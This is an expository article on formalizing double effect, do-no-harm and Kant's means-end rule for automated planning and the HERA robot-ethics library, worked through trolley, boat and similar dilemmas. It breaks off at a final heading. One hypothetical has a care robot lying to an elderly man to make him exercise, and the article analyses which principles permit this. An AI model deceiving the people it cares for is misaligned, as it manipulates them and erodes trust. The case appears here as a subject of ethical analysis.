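# Formalizing double effect and other causal principles of permissibility in automated planning

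## The doctrine, planning and causal models

The doctrine of double effect is a principle in moral philosophy about actions that have both good and bad results. It holds that a person may sometimes cause harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, but may not cause that harm as a means to the same good. Catholic theologians developed the doctrine over several centuries, and people still use it in arguments about pain relief for dying patients and about bombing military targets near civilians.

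More recently, some computer scientists have tried to turn the doctrine into a test that a program can run, along with related rules such as the ban on causing harm and Kant's rule against treating people merely as means. They often apply these tests to a plan, a sequence of actions a machine has worked out to reach a goal. The tests depend on what would have happened if part of the plan had been different, and a program can work that out only from an exact description of the plan and of what causes what.

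### Double effect and the trolley cases

Historians usually trace the doctrine of double effect to the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas. Augustine had held that a private person may not kill even to save his own life. In the article *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense?*, Aquinas answered that one act can have two effects, in this case saving one's life and killing the attacker, and that the act's moral character depends on which effect the agent intends. He added that a defender who uses more violence than necessary acts unlawfully, even with a good intention.

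Scholars disagree about whether this is already the modern doctrine, and Mangan, in *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect*, traces the disagreement to the word "intend". If intending covers only a person's ultimate goal, then Aquinas merely ruled out killing for its own sake, and a defender could still choose the attacker's death as the means of survival. If intending covers means as well, the death has to be a real side effect. Mangan prefers the second reading, partly because Aquinas lets soldiers intend to kill for the sake of the common good, and there the killing is plainly a means. The later history is clearer. Theologians of the sixteenth century applied the idea case by case, a treatise from Salamanca of 1647 handled it as something close to a general principle, and Gury's textbook of 1850 gave it its modern form. Mangan states that form as four conditions, all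 of which must hold together:

1. The action in itself is good, or at least morally indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
3. The good effect does not come about by means of the bad one.
4. There is a proportionately serious reason for permitting the bad effect.

The third condition is the one that requires a causal model. The version in the *New Catholic Encyclopedia*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* reproduces, ties it to the order of causality, and not necessarily to "the order of time". A program therefore has to work out whether the good depended on the harm, not just whether the harm came first. The same version also requires an agent who could get the good effect without the bad one to do so, which means checking alternatives to the plan as well as the plan itself. The five-condition test that computer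 scientists later wrote for plans has no such clause.

Harm that is foreseen but not intended is not always excusable. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, compared merchants who sold cooking oil they knew was poisonous with out-of-work gravediggers who gave out the same oil to create work for themselves. Only the gravediggers wanted anyone to die. The merchants are still murderers, because earning a living does not come close to justifying the deaths, and so their act fails the fourth condition.

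The same paper contains the first trolley case, in which the driver of a runaway tram must choose between a track with five men on it and a track with one. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, replaced the driver with a bystander and added a contrasting case, and most formal work starts from her pair. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five workmen, and the bystander can throw a switch that turns it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop the trolley from hitting five people is to shove a heavy man off a bridge into its path, which will kill him. Both cases set one death against five, but Thomson thought the bystander may throw the switch, and reported that everybody she asked about the shove called it impermissible.

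Double effect seems to explain the difference. The man on the side track contributes nothing to the rescue, since the five would be just as safe if that track were empty. On the bridge, the rescue depends on the man's body stopping the trolley. Thomson turned this idea into a test that a program could almost evaluate: the agent uses the one to save the five only if the agent could not have saved them had the one vanished just before the agent acted.

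Thomson didn't trust this test. If the side track loops back towards the five, and the man on it is heavy enough to stop the trolley, then the rescue does need him, and the test treats the bystander like someone who shoves a man off a bridge. Thomson could not believe that an extra bit of track made a major moral difference. Her own explanation was that toppling a man off a bridge infringes one of his rights, while turning a trolley onto a track infringes nobody's. By 2008, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Thomson, who had made the cases famous, had changed her mind about the switch and argued that the bystander should leave it alone. The two familiar verdicts are therefore a useful but disputed check on a formal test.

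The doctrine also faces an old and unsolved difficulty, which philosophers call the problem of closeness. Foot imagined explorers trapped in a flooding cave behind a fat man who is stuck in its mouth. They could blow him up with dynamite and claim that they only wanted him out of the way and that his death was a side effect. Foot thought this defence obviously failed, but she admitted that defenders of the doctrine would struggle to say how close to the agent's aim a harm must be before it counts as part of that aim. Whoever writes a formal model must choose whether "blown out of the cave" and "dead" are two facts or one.

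Thomson warned against regarding a human act as "a solid nugget, without internal structure". A planning language supplies some of that structure.

### Plans, facts and exogenous events

In classical planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program looks for a sequence of actions that leads from a known starting point to a goal. In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel extended a standard planning language with the elements needed for a moral test.

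The language describes the world with state variables, each with a finite list of possible values. A fact is a variable with a value, such as man=dead, and a state is one fact for every variable. An action has a precondition, which is a set of facts that must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true. Effects can be conditional, so the same action can do different things in different states. The goal is also a set of facts, and a plan is a sequence of the agent's actions that leads from the initial state to a state where all the goal facts hold. The agent can always take the empty action, which does nothing for one step. Exogenous events can also change the world, and each happens without the agent at a set time if its precondition holds.

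Lindner and colleagues model the switch case with four variables. "Man" stands for the one workman and "men" for the five, and each is either alive or dead. The other two variables are the tram's position (start, left track or right track) and the lever's direction (left or right). At first everyone is alive, the tram is at the start and the lever points right, towards the five. The goal is men=alive. The agent has one action, pull, which has no precondition and flips the lever to the other side. The only exogenous event, advance, happens at times 1 and 2. If the tram is at the start, advance moves it onto the track that the lever selects. If the tram is already on a track, advance kills whoever is there.

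The model also needs a moral value u, which assigns a number to every action and every fact, negative for bad ones and positive for good ones. Here man=alive gets 1, man=dead gets −1, men=alive gets 5 and men=dead gets −5. Everything else, including the pull, gets 0. The value of a state is the sum of its facts' values.

| | Agent pulls the lever | Agent does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Start | all alive, tram at start (value 6) | all alive, tram at start (value 6) |
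| After time 1 | all alive, tram on left track (value 6) | all alive, tram on right track (value 6) |
| After time 2 | man=dead, men=alive (value 4) | man=alive, men=dead (value −4) |

The footbridge model is smaller. The action push requires the man to be on the bridge and has the effect man=deadOnTrack, so the model represents his falling and dying as a single fact. The event advance happens once and kills the five if the man is still on the bridge. With the values that Lindner and colleagues chose, pushing ends at −1 + 5 = 4 and doing nothing ends at 1 − 5 = −4, as in the switch case. Scoring the final state therefore can't distinguish the two cases. The only moral value that differs is that of the action itself, 0 for the pull and −1 for the push, and the modellers set that difference by hand.

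Scoring actions separately creates a different problem. Suppose a household robot has to smash a glass cabinet to reach a sick man's medicine. The broken glass has a value of −1, the man's illness −5 and his recovery 5. The score starts at −5, drops to −6 when the robot breaks the glass, and rises to 4 once the man has had the medicine. A rule against any action that lowers the score would stop the robot from breaking the cabinet and leave the man ill. Lindner and colleagues give this as a reason for judging whole plans, since an early loss may be necessary for a larger gain later.

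Step-by-step judgement can also err by missing harm. In the switch case, the pull has a value of 0 and the state right after it still has a value of 6. The man dies one step later, while the agent is doing nothing. Anyone checking only the pull and its immediate result would find no harm.

Judging the plan by its final state also omits from the sum any harm that the plan causes and later repairs. Lindner and colleagues leave it to the modeller to add facts that record such a harm in the final state.

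Lindner and colleagues' last addition is a rule for counterfactuals. To find out what would have happened without some action, the program replaces it with the empty action and reruns the rest of the plan. Under the ordinary rules, this would often make the whole plan inapplicable. For example, if a plan is to open a door and then walk through it, removing the first action leaves the second without its precondition. For counterfactual questions, the program therefore skips any action whose precondition no longer holds and continues with the next. Exogenous events still happen on schedule, and conditional effects can differ from those in the original run.

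### Interventions and but-for causes

The general theory behind such what-if questions is that of structural causal models. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* explains, a model of this kind consists of variables and a set of equations, which show how each variable depends on its immediate causes. Take a light switch and a bulb, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- Switch = Hand (the switch is on if a hand has pressed it down)
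- Bulb = Switch × Power (the bulb glows if the switch is on and there is current)

Hand and Power have no equations because factors outside the model determine their values. These inputs are called exogenous variables, and they are different from the exogenous events of planning, which are changes that occur while a plan runs. Given the inputs, the equations determine the values of all the other variables. With Hand = 1 and Power = 1, the switch is on and the bulb glows.

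An intervention sets a variable to a fixed value, overriding whatever would normally determine it. In the model, that value replaces the variable's equation, and the other equations stay the same. If someone smashes the bulb, for example, Bulb = 0 replaces the second equation and the switch stays on. A passer-by who sees a dark window might infer that the switch is off, reasoning from effect to cause, but an intervention changes only the variable it sets and whatever lies downstream. If someone forces the switch off instead, the bulb goes dark, but it remains true that a hand pressed the switch.

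The simplest definition of a cause using interventions is the but-for cause, a fact without which the effect would not have occurred. Suppose the switch was on and the bulb was glowing. Setting Switch to 0 makes the bulb go out, so the switch's being on was a but-for cause of the glow, as was the current.

Lawyers use this test widely, though *Mathematical Explanations* (2024) repeats a well-known warning that it does not always suffice. If a second lamp is also on in the room, switching off either one leaves the room lit, so neither is a but-for cause of the light, even though switching off both would make the room dark. More elaborate definitions handle cases like this, and they build on the simple test. Halpern proved in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) that every but-for cause also counts as a cause under all three versions of the definition he compares,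 so the test gives no false positives under those definitions.

*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) points out that when a later decision responds to an earlier one, changing the earlier one also changes the conditions under which the agent makes the later one. A fixed plan avoids part of this problem, because the replay keeps the later actions as written and skips only those that have become impossible. The problem with the two lamps remains, because two actions in a plan may each be enough to cause the same harm, and then leaving out either one alone does not prevent the harm.

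To catch such cases, a program has to try leaving out different combinations of actions, and a plan of 20 actions has more than a million subsets. Scoring the final state takes only one run of the plan and one sum, but the sum is 4 for both the switch and the footbridge. What does a causal model of a plan add to a score for its outcome, and how much computation does it require?

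## Judging a single action with a causal model

The simplest case is judging a single action outside any plan. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) presents a software library that does this. HERA stands for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents", which are hybrid because they can apply several moral principles to one description of a situation. An action that several principles allow will probably be acceptable to more people, and when the principles disagree, a robot can pause and ask someone. Because the description stays fixed while the principle varies, users can also see which verdicts change when causal information is considered in addition to a score.

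Bentzen had already formalized double effect for a rescue robot. In the experiment behind this work, a robot turned people, represented by other robots, away from a dangerous area by moving in front of them, which caused slight discomfort. When two people were equally far away, the robot could waver between them and save neither. The University of Edinburgh's *Machine Ethics* course uses this experiment to teach HERA. Bentzen determined whether double effect permits an action by checking whether a particular formula is true in a model, and HERA works the same way.

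### The parts of the model

HERA's description of a situation is a causal agency model, which has six parts:

- **A**, the action variables. Each is true if the agent takes that action.
- **C**, the consequence variables, such as "the five die". These are also either true or false.
- **F**, the equations. There is one for each consequence, and it fixes whether that consequence is true, given the actions and the other consequences.
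- **I**, the intentions. For each action, this is a set containing the action itself and whatever results the agent wants from it. The action must have some influence on those results.
- **u**, the moral values, which are whole numbers.
- **W**, the options open to the agent. Each option makes exactly one action true.

The equations must not be circular, so a program can work out the consequences in layers, starting with those that depend only on the actions.

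HERA uses the but-for test to identify causes, and c ⇝ d below means that c is a but-for cause of d. Lindner and colleagues consider more elaborate definitions of cause unnecessary for their purposes. If an action is a but-for cause of something, they call that thing a "direct consequence" of the action, even when many causal steps separate the two.

An action a is permissible under double effect if it meets all five of these conditions:

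1. u(a) ≥ 0. The action is good or neutral in itself.
2. For every consequence c, if I(c) then u(c) ≥ 0. The agent intends nothing bad.
3. For some consequence c, I(c) and u(c) > 0. The agent intends something good.
4. For no consequences c and d is it true that c ⇝ d, u(c) < 0 and u(d) > 0. Nothing good depends on something bad.
5. u(cons) > 0, where cons stands for all the direct consequences of a, and their values are added up. The good outweighs the bad.

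These conditions follow the textbook doctrine fairly closely, except that they split the rule about intention in two. But the last condition is a lenient reading of "a proportionately serious reason", since a surplus of a single point is enough.

### The switch, the boat and the lie

In HERA's model of the trolley switch, the agent can either throw the switch or refrain, and there are two equations:

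- OneDies := Throw
- FiveDie := not Throw

Deaths and survivals have the same moral values as in the planning version of this case. An agent who throws the switch intends the five to survive.

Möllney's (2019) bachelor's thesis on explaining HERA's verdicts, *Berechnung von Gründen unter verschiedenen ethischen Prinzipien*, checks this case one condition at a time. Throwing the switch has a value of 0, so it is neutral. The agent does not intend the one death but does intend the survival of the five, which is good. For condition 4, the program sets OneDies to false and leaves Throw true, which is like imagining an empty side track. Because FiveDie depends only on Throw, the five still survive, so the death is a side effect. The values add up to −1 + 5 = 4, and double effect permits the action.

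The double-effect verdict would reverse if survival had a value of 0 instead of a positive value. The agent would no longer intend anything of positive value, so condition 3 would fail, and the sum in condition 5 would drop to −1. Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues (2017), in *Perceived Difficulty of Moral Dilemmas Depends on Their Causal Structure*, used the same model and considered a value of 0 because the five were alive to begin with. They noted that this would not affect their own findings, which did not involve double effect.

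In the second dilemma, an overloaded boat is about to sink. If the crew throws the biggest man into the sea, he will die but the other three passengers will live.

- Sinks := not Overboard
- ManDies := Overboard or Sinks
- ThreeDie := Sinks

His death has a value of −1, the deaths of the three have a value of −3, and survival again has positive values. The crew intends to save the three. Double effect permits the throw, which is surprising because the case closely resembles the footbridge case.

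Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that the throw seems to break condition 4. They reply that the throw is not a but-for cause of the man's death, because he would have drowned anyway. If Overboard is false, the boat sinks and ManDies is still true. This is correct, but condition 4 concerns whether anything good depended on the death, not what caused it. To test that, the program has to keep Overboard true and set ManDies to false. The boat still stays afloat and the three still live. Their rescue depends on the man leaving the boat, and no equation connects it to his death.

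The man would have died anyway, but this affects only condition 5. Since the throw did not cause his death, the death is not counted in the sum, which is 3 instead of 2. Suppose instead that he had the only life jacket on board and would have survived the sinking, but the crew took it from him before throwing him in. The second equation becomes ManDies := Overboard. The throw now kills someone who would otherwise have lived, but double effect still permits it because nothing good depends on his death and the sum is still positive.

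The throw is permitted, then, because the modeler gave the man's death its own variable, separate from the causal path to the rescue. In Möllney's model of the footbridge, which has two equations, ManDies := Push and FiveLive := ManDies, the rescue depends on the death, so the push fails condition 4. Someone could model the boat case the same way and get the opposite verdict. This is a new form of Foot's problem of closeness, and it arises again when a program tests whole plans for harmful means.

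In the third dilemma, a care robot looks after Mr Smith, an elderly man who will not exercise. The robot gets him to exercise by falsely telling him that it will go to the junkyard if it fails to motivate him.

- FalseBelief := Lie
- Motivated := FalseBelief
- Exercises := Motivated
- Healthy := Exercises

The model gives the false belief a value of −1, good health 5 and poor health −5, and treats lying as neutral in itself. The robot intends only that Mr Smith be healthy, so it intends something good and nothing bad, and the sum is −1 + 5 = 4. Only condition 4 fails, because the deception is a means to Mr Smith's good health. If the program sets FalseBelief to false, he has no motivation, doesn't exercise and doesn't get healthy.

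A modeller who thinks lying is wrong in itself can attach the −1 to the action instead. Double effect still forbids the lie, but now because it violates condition 1.

The lie and the switch both total 4 but receive opposite verdicts, entirely because their equations differ. The causal condition is also all-or-nothing, so the lie would remain forbidden even if it added decades to Mr Smith's life. The condition does not take intentions into account either. Suppose surgeons later use the organs of the man on the side track to save a patient whom the bystander has never heard of. Something good now depends on the man's death, so throwing the switch becomes impermissible under HERA's wording. The traditional doctrine would still permit the action, because the bystander was not using the man's death for anything.

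### Two principles without causes

Lindner and colleagues evaluated the same three models with two principles that consider only outcomes. The utilitarian principle permits an option if no alternative has a higher total value. The Pareto principle permits an option if no alternative dominates it. An alternative dominates an option if it keeps all of the option's good consequences, adds no bad ones, and is better in at least one respect. Quantities don't matter in Pareto comparisons, so saving a million people does not dominate doing nothing if it results in the death of one person who would otherwise have lived.

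| Dilemma | Option | Utilitarian | Pareto | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Throw the switch | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| Switch | Refrain | forbidden | permitted | no verdict |
| Boat | Throw the man overboard | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| Boat | Refrain | forbidden | forbidden | no verdict |
| Care robot | Lie | permitted | permitted | forbidden |
| Care robot | Refrain | forbidden | permitted | no verdict |

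In the switch case, each option spares someone whom the other kills, so neither dominates. Neither option dominates in the lie case either, because lying gives Mr Smith his health but also a false belief, while refraining gives him neither. In the boat case, throwing the man overboard dominates doing nothing, because all four people would otherwise die and this saves three of them without adding a death.

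Double effect gives no verdict on refraining because of how HERA represents inaction. Refraining has its own action variable, which appears in none of the equations. Setting it to false changes nothing, so refraining is never a but-for cause of anything. Lindner and colleagues chose this representation to capture the idea that someone who refrains may let harm happen but does not cause it. If they had represented refraining as "not Throw", it would have been a but-for cause of the five deaths.

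They mark the principle as not applicable because there are no direct consequences to assess. Elsewhere in the same paper, however, they call refraining permissible in the switch and lying cases. Möllney instead found that refraining is forbidden in the switch case, because the agent intends nothing good and one survival and five deaths add up to −4. Refraining is also forbidden if the definition is read literally, because the values of an empty set of consequences add up to 0 and condition 5 requires a sum above 0. In the lying case, the care robot would then be forbidden both to lie and to refrain from lying.

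All of these verdicts also depend on values that a person supplied. HERA can relax this by using several causal agency models, each with its own values and probability. In Lindner and colleagues' example, a robot is unsure whether baking people a cake is good or bad, and whether killing three of them is good or bad. It starts with four equally likely models, one for each combination. After the robot observes someone praising a cake and someone condemning a death, the probability that double effect permits baking rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the probability that double effect permits killing falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Double effect does not itself protect against mistaken values, because it permits the killing in every model where the deaths count as good.

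### Giving reasons for a verdict

Lindner and colleagues put HERA into IMMANUEL, a talking robot head. HERA returns each verdict with a list of the conditions the action met or violated, and the robot fits these into stored sentence patterns. It can explain, for example, that double effect rules out a lie because the lie would use a bad means. In *Discussions About Lying With An Ethical Reasoning Robot*, Lindner, Wächter and Bentzen had people discuss with IMMANUEL whether lying was permissible in a particular situation. The robot first expressed uncertainty, then disagreed with the person's view, and finally asked for a justification.

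Naming the violated condition is a reasonable way to explain a prohibition. A permission is harder to explain, because every condition holds and listing them all is tedious. *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles*, by Lindner and Möllney, presents a general method for picking out the facts that mattered. Its main example is a trolley case with one person on each track, judged by the do-no-harm principle, which in HERA forbids an action that is a but-for cause of anything bad. The principle forbids pulling the lever, because person 2 would otherwise have lived, and permits refraining.

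When the program applies a principle to a particular case, the principle becomes a long formula built from simple statements, such as "person 1's death is bad" or "refraining causes person 1's death". Lindner and Möllney define two kinds of reason in terms of this formula:

- A **sufficient reason** is a minimal set of true statements that guarantees the verdict, whatever else is true. Logicians call this a prime implicant.
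- A **necessary reason** is a minimal statement, possibly of the form "either this or that", that has to be true for the verdict to stand. Logicians call this a prime implicate.

Two reasons are each sufficient for refraining to be permissible. One is that it causes neither person 1's death nor person 2's survival. The other is that it does not cause person 1's death, and person 2's survival is not bad. Both are correct, but the parts about person 2 are unnecessary. One of the necessary reasons is also clumsy, namely that either refraining does not cause person 2's survival or that survival is not bad. Lindner and Möllney get a better explanation by looking for necessary reasons that are also part of a sufficient one, an idea they adapted from the philosopher J. L. Mackie's account of causes. The only reason that qualifies is that refraining does not cause person 1's death, which is also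 the reason most people would give.

The method fails when a verdict has more than one adequate ground. Suppose that pulling the lever kills both people. Each death is a sufficient reason to forbid the action, but neither is necessary, because the action would still be forbidden if only the other death occurred. The necessary reasons are now all either-or statements, such as "pulling causes person 1's death or person 2's death". None of these is part of a sufficient reason, so the program finds no overlap. The two lamps raised the same problem for causes of light. Awkwardly, the neat explanation disappears when the action gets worse, and Lindner and Möllney only advise that software turning reasons into sentences should be ready to use the other kinds of reason.

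Double effect, with its five conditions, produces far more reasons than do-no-harm. Möllney tried it on a case in which terrorists have hijacked a plane with 100 passengers and plan to fly it into a building with 500 people inside. The government can shoot the plane down over a desert. Double effect permits this, and her program returned twelve separate necessary reasons. One was that the passengers' deaths were not what saved the 500 people, and another, true but barely relevant, was that they were not what saved the building. The program could not rank these reasons. It also took 4 minutes and 39 seconds to put the formula into the required form, for a model with only three consequences. Keeping related parts of the formula together made the output easier to read and, in this case, left two sufficient reasons against refraining instead of nine.

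Even a short and correct reason can be the wrong thing to say. Lindner and Möllney cite the philosopher Michael Stocker's example of visiting a friend in hospital. The program would accept "I visit you because doing so does not cause harm" as a reason, but the friend would hope to hear about affection.

### Whether people notice the structure

Some psychologists also think that the causal structure of a dilemma shapes how people judge it. When people judge two dilemmas in a row, their first answer sometimes influences their second, though often only when the dilemmas come in a particular order. In *Transfer effects between moral dilemmas*, Wiegmann and Waldmann (2014) attributed this asymmetry to the causal structure of the dilemmas and how people evaluate each one by default.

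Kuhnert and colleagues used HERA's models to predict how difficult people would find a dilemma. They expected it to be harder when the utilitarian and Pareto principles conflict. The two principles disagree about refraining in the switch case, but agree that the crew should act in the boat case. The researchers added a second conflicting case, in which doctors can save either a pregnant woman or her unborn triplets. Its equations match those for the switch case, so it should be about as hard. They also modelled a hijacked plane case with the same structure as the boat case, but did not test it.

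They recruited 60 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant saw three pairs of dilemmas side by side and chose which decision in each pair was harder, assuming the aim was to save lives.

| Pair | Judged harder | Judged harder |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy and switch | pregnancy: 30 | switch: 30 |
| Pregnancy and boat | pregnancy: 38 | boat: 22 |
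| Switch and boat | switch: 44 | boat: 16 |

The pattern matches the prediction. The result for the switch and the boat is strong, with a reported p-value of at most 0.001. The result for the pregnancy and the boat is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper reports a p-value of at most 0.05, but an exact two-sided test on 38 against 22 gives about 0.052, just above the usual threshold. The even split in the first pair is consistent with equal difficulty, but a sample of 60 could easily miss a modest difference.

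After each choice, participants used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how much harder the chosen dilemma was. Kuhnert and colleagues found no significant differences in these ratings. The few people who thought the boat was harder than the switch gave an average rating of 44, compared with 50 for those who chose the switch.

The whole comparison depended on one story about a boat, and that story differs from the others in more than its equations. For instance, the crew members are in danger themselves, while the bystander at the switch is not. Kuhnert and colleagues called their results preliminary and recommended a replication with more people and better-balanced materials.

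It is also unclear what the study tested, because a list of who dies under each option would have produced the same prediction, with no equations and no but-for test. The utilitarian and Pareto principles depend only on outcomes, and the predicted difference arises because the man on the boat dies either way, whereas the person killed by throwing the switch would otherwise have lived. Double effect, the only one of the three principles that uses causes, permits both throwing the switch and throwing the man overboard, so it gives no reason to expect people to find one harder than the other.

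## Kant's rule against treating people merely as means

Double effect limits the use of harm as a means. The eighteenth-century German philosopher Immanuel Kant also limited the use of people as means, whether or not it harms them. Under the second formulation of the categorical imperative, his supreme principle of morality, everyone must always treat humanity, in themselves and in others, as an end and "never merely as a means".

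Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, turned this rule into a test that HERA can run. Their test requires that if an agent treats someone as a means, one of the agent's goals must also benefit that person. They call this a rational reconstruction and do not claim that it is the correct interpretation of Kant. Bentzen and Lindner (2017) is a shorter version with the same title that explains some of the verdicts more fully.

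### Patients, ends and means

A Kantian causal agency model keeps the actions, consequences and equations of the basic model but has no moral values. It has these parts instead:

- **P**, the moral patients. These are the people whose treatment matters in the situation, including the agent.
- **K**, the affect relation. Each entry says that an action or consequence affects a particular patient, either for the better (+) or for the worse (−).
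- **G**, the goals. For each action, this is the set of consequences the agent wants from it.
- **B**, the background variables, such as whether a light bulb is broken.

The entries in K have a sign but no size, so losing a leg and losing a dollar are both just a minus.

An agent treats a person as an end if at least one goal of the action affects that person for the better and no goal affects them for the worse. Lindner and Bentzen offer two definitions of treating a person p as a means by doing action a:

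- **Reading 1**: for some v and some goal g, a ⇝ v, v affects p, and v ⇝ g. Something that affects the person helps to bring about a goal.
- **Reading 2**: for some v, a ⇝ v and v affects p. The action has some effect on the person, whether or not this helps the agent.

Here v can be a consequence or the action itself, since every action is a but-for cause of itself. It makes no difference whether v is good or bad for the person. The action is permissible if the agent also treats as an end everyone they treat as a means. Reading 2 is stricter because it covers everyone Reading 1 covers and often more. Lindner and Bentzen consider Reading 1 closer to the everyday meaning of the phrase and Reading 2 closer to what some people expect of a Kantian ethics, and they let the modeller choose.

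Bentzen and Lindner's model of the switch case has a survival variable for each of the six people. Survival is good for the person concerned and death is bad, and the agent's goal is that the five survive. Under Reading 1, the agent does not treat the sixth person, who is on the side track, as a means, because he dies only as a side effect, as he did under double effect. Pulling the switch is therefore permissible. Under Reading 2, he is treated as a means because the pull causes his death. None of the agent's goals benefits him, so the pull is forbidden. They add that refraining is permissible under both readings.

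Since K contains no amounts, Reading 2 would forbid the pull even if there were a million people on the main track. It also forbids some side effects that nobody would mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* describes a runner who enjoys hearing a stranger sing as he walks by, and says that she doesn't seem to be using him. He doesn't seem to be using her either, but if he knows that she enjoys it, Reading 2 forbids him to sing unless her enjoyment is one of his goals. If he hasn't noticed her, he may sing, because the model includes only people whom the agent knowingly affects.

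Reading 1 gives the expected verdict on the switch only because the modellers attached the minus sign to the sixth person's death. In some of their other models, they attach effects to the action. Someone could reasonably say that pulling the lever affects the sixth person for the worse, since it sends a trolley at him. The pull also causes the rescue, so he would then be a means under Reading 1, and the pull would be forbidden.

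The same choice matters for the overloaded boat. Double effect permitted the crew to throw the big man into the sea because the model gave his death its own variable, separate from the path to the rescue. If the throw itself affects him for the worse, Kant's rule forbids it under either reading, which is probably the verdict most people want. However, the definitions do not specify when an action itself counts as affecting someone.

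### Flowers, amputation and false promises

Lindner and Bentzen use four small models to illustrate what Kant called strict duties. The two readings agree on all of them.

| Case | Equations | Effects on people | Goal | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | AliceHappy := Give; CeliaHappy := AliceHappy | each woman's happiness is good for her | CeliaHappy | forbidden |
| Amputation | Survives := Amputate | amputation is bad for Bob, survival is good for him | Survives | permitted |
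| Suicide | Dead := Suicide | the act affects Bob | Dead | forbidden |
| False promise | KeepsMoney := Borrow | borrowing and keeping the money are good for Bob, bad for Alice | KeepsMoney | forbidden |

In the flowers case, Bob gives Alice flowers because seeing her happy will make Celia happy. Both women gain and nobody loses, so utilitarianism and double effect permit the gift. Kant's rule forbids it because Alice's happiness is a means to Celia's but isn't one of Bob's goals. If he adds it to his goals, the gift becomes permissible, even though the equations and outcomes stay the same. A rule based only on equations and outcomes therefore couldn't distinguish the two versions.

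In the amputation case, Bob loses a leg in order to survive. He uses himself as a means, but the goal benefits him, so he also treats himself as an end. Double effect is stricter and rules out the amputation. This model attaches the harm to the action itself, so the action fails HERA's first condition. If the modeller instead made the loss of the leg a separate consequence on which Bob's survival depends, the action would fail the fourth condition, the ban on harmful means.

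The care robot lied to Mr Smith to make him exercise. Because his health is the robot's goal, Kant's rule also permits this lie, which double effect forbade. The result is awkward for a rule taken from Kant, who thought liars treat even themselves merely as means.

The suicide model has nearly the same structure as the amputation model. Bob is in pain and wants to die. Lindner and Bentzen argue that he cannot benefit from his goal because he will no longer exist, so he treats himself as a means but not as an end. The modeller enters this philosophical premise by leaving the goal out of K. A modeller who made relief from pain the goal, and counted it as good for Bob, would get the opposite verdict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is also difficult to see how, on Kant's own view, people who violate duties to themselves treat themselves merely as means.

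In the false-promise case, one of Kant's own examples, Bob borrows 100 dollars from Alice and intends never to repay it. The borrowing makes her a means, and his only goal is bad for her. But the model contains no promise or deception, so it would fit equally well if Bob had picked her pocket. Kant thought the act was wrong because the lender cannot possibly agree to what the borrower is doing.

Kleingeld (2020) builds on that remark in *How to Use Someone 'Merely as a Means'*. She argues that agents must, as a matter of principle, make their use of other people conditional on those people's genuine consent, so it is not enough that the consent happens to exist. She imagines a genocidal dictator who selects victims for medical experiments. One victim sincerely agrees because he expects the results to help humanity, but the dictator laughs at his consent and would have used him anyway. It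 therefore seems odd to say that the dictator uses every victim except him merely as a means.

Lindner and Bentzen's model does not represent consent. A surgeon who cuts off an unwilling patient's leg to save his life passes their test just as Bob does. Their rule does better than a simple consent rule in another case Kleingeld discusses, in which a jogger has collapsed and stopped breathing. She can't consent to resuscitation, so the consent rule appears to forbid it, while their rule permits it because her survival is the goal. To capture Kleingeld's proposal fully, the model would have to include both consent and what the agent would have done if the person had refused.

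### The taxi driver's earnings

Lindner and Bentzen acknowledge that their rule is demanding. It requires someone who takes a taxi to have the driver's earnings among their goals, and someone who fights off a would-be murderer to have a goal that benefits the attacker, such as keeping him out of jail.

These demands are hard to defend. Most people would not criticise a passenger who thinks only about getting home but pays the full fare and is polite. Kant gave the example of a customer who uses a mason to build a house while the mason uses the customer to earn money. On a consent-based account, such an exchange can be acceptable even if neither cares whether the other gains. The demands are even harder to defend in the self-defence case. Aquinas required the defender only to aim at saving his own life and use no more force than necessary, but these demands also require him to wish his attacker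 well in some respect.

The rule is also too easy to satisfy, because one small benefit is enough. Suppose a surgeon kills a man and uses his organs to save five patients, but also has the goal of giving him an excellent last meal. The meal is good for him, and his death is a means rather than a goal, so none of the surgeon's goals is bad for him. The surgeon therefore treats him as an end, and both readings permit the killing, even though philosophers commonly use organ theft as a clear example of treating someone merely as a means. The rule could exclude this case by requiring the benefit to outweigh what the person suffers, but the model would then need a number for how good or bad each effect is for each person.

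### Helping others and developing talents

Kant also recognised wider duties, which leave people some freedom about how to fulfil them. In Lindner and Bentzen's example, Alice is drowning after an accident and Bob can rescue her or refrain. The equation is Drown := Accident and not Rescue. Both options are permissible under both readings, because Bob doesn't use Alice by ignoring her. Kant agreed that someone who refuses to help is not using anyone merely as a means, as Kleingeld points out, but he still thought the refusal was wrong.

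Lindner and Bentzen therefore add a "meritorious principle", which requires choosing a permissible action whose goals benefit the most people. Rescuing Alice has a goal that benefits one person and refraining has no goals, so Bob must rescue her. If several actions tie, he can choose any of them.

This principle widens the gap between the two readings in the switch case. Under Reading 1, both options are permissible, but the bystander must now pull the lever because that action's goals benefit five people. Under Reading 2, only refraining is permissible, so the bystander must let the five die. Because the principle considers how many people benefit but not how much, it would favour singing to two people over saving one person's life.

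Lindner and Bentzen could not handle another of Kant's cases and left it as an open problem. In this case, Bob could become a great artist but would rather be lazy. Kant thought Bob should develop his talents. But being lazy doesn't use anyone as a means, and each option has a goal that benefits only Bob, so the meritorious principle produces a tie. Adding an audience that would enjoy the art could give the right verdict, but for the wrong reason, since Kant regarded developing one's talents as a duty to oneself.

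### Testing a universal law instead

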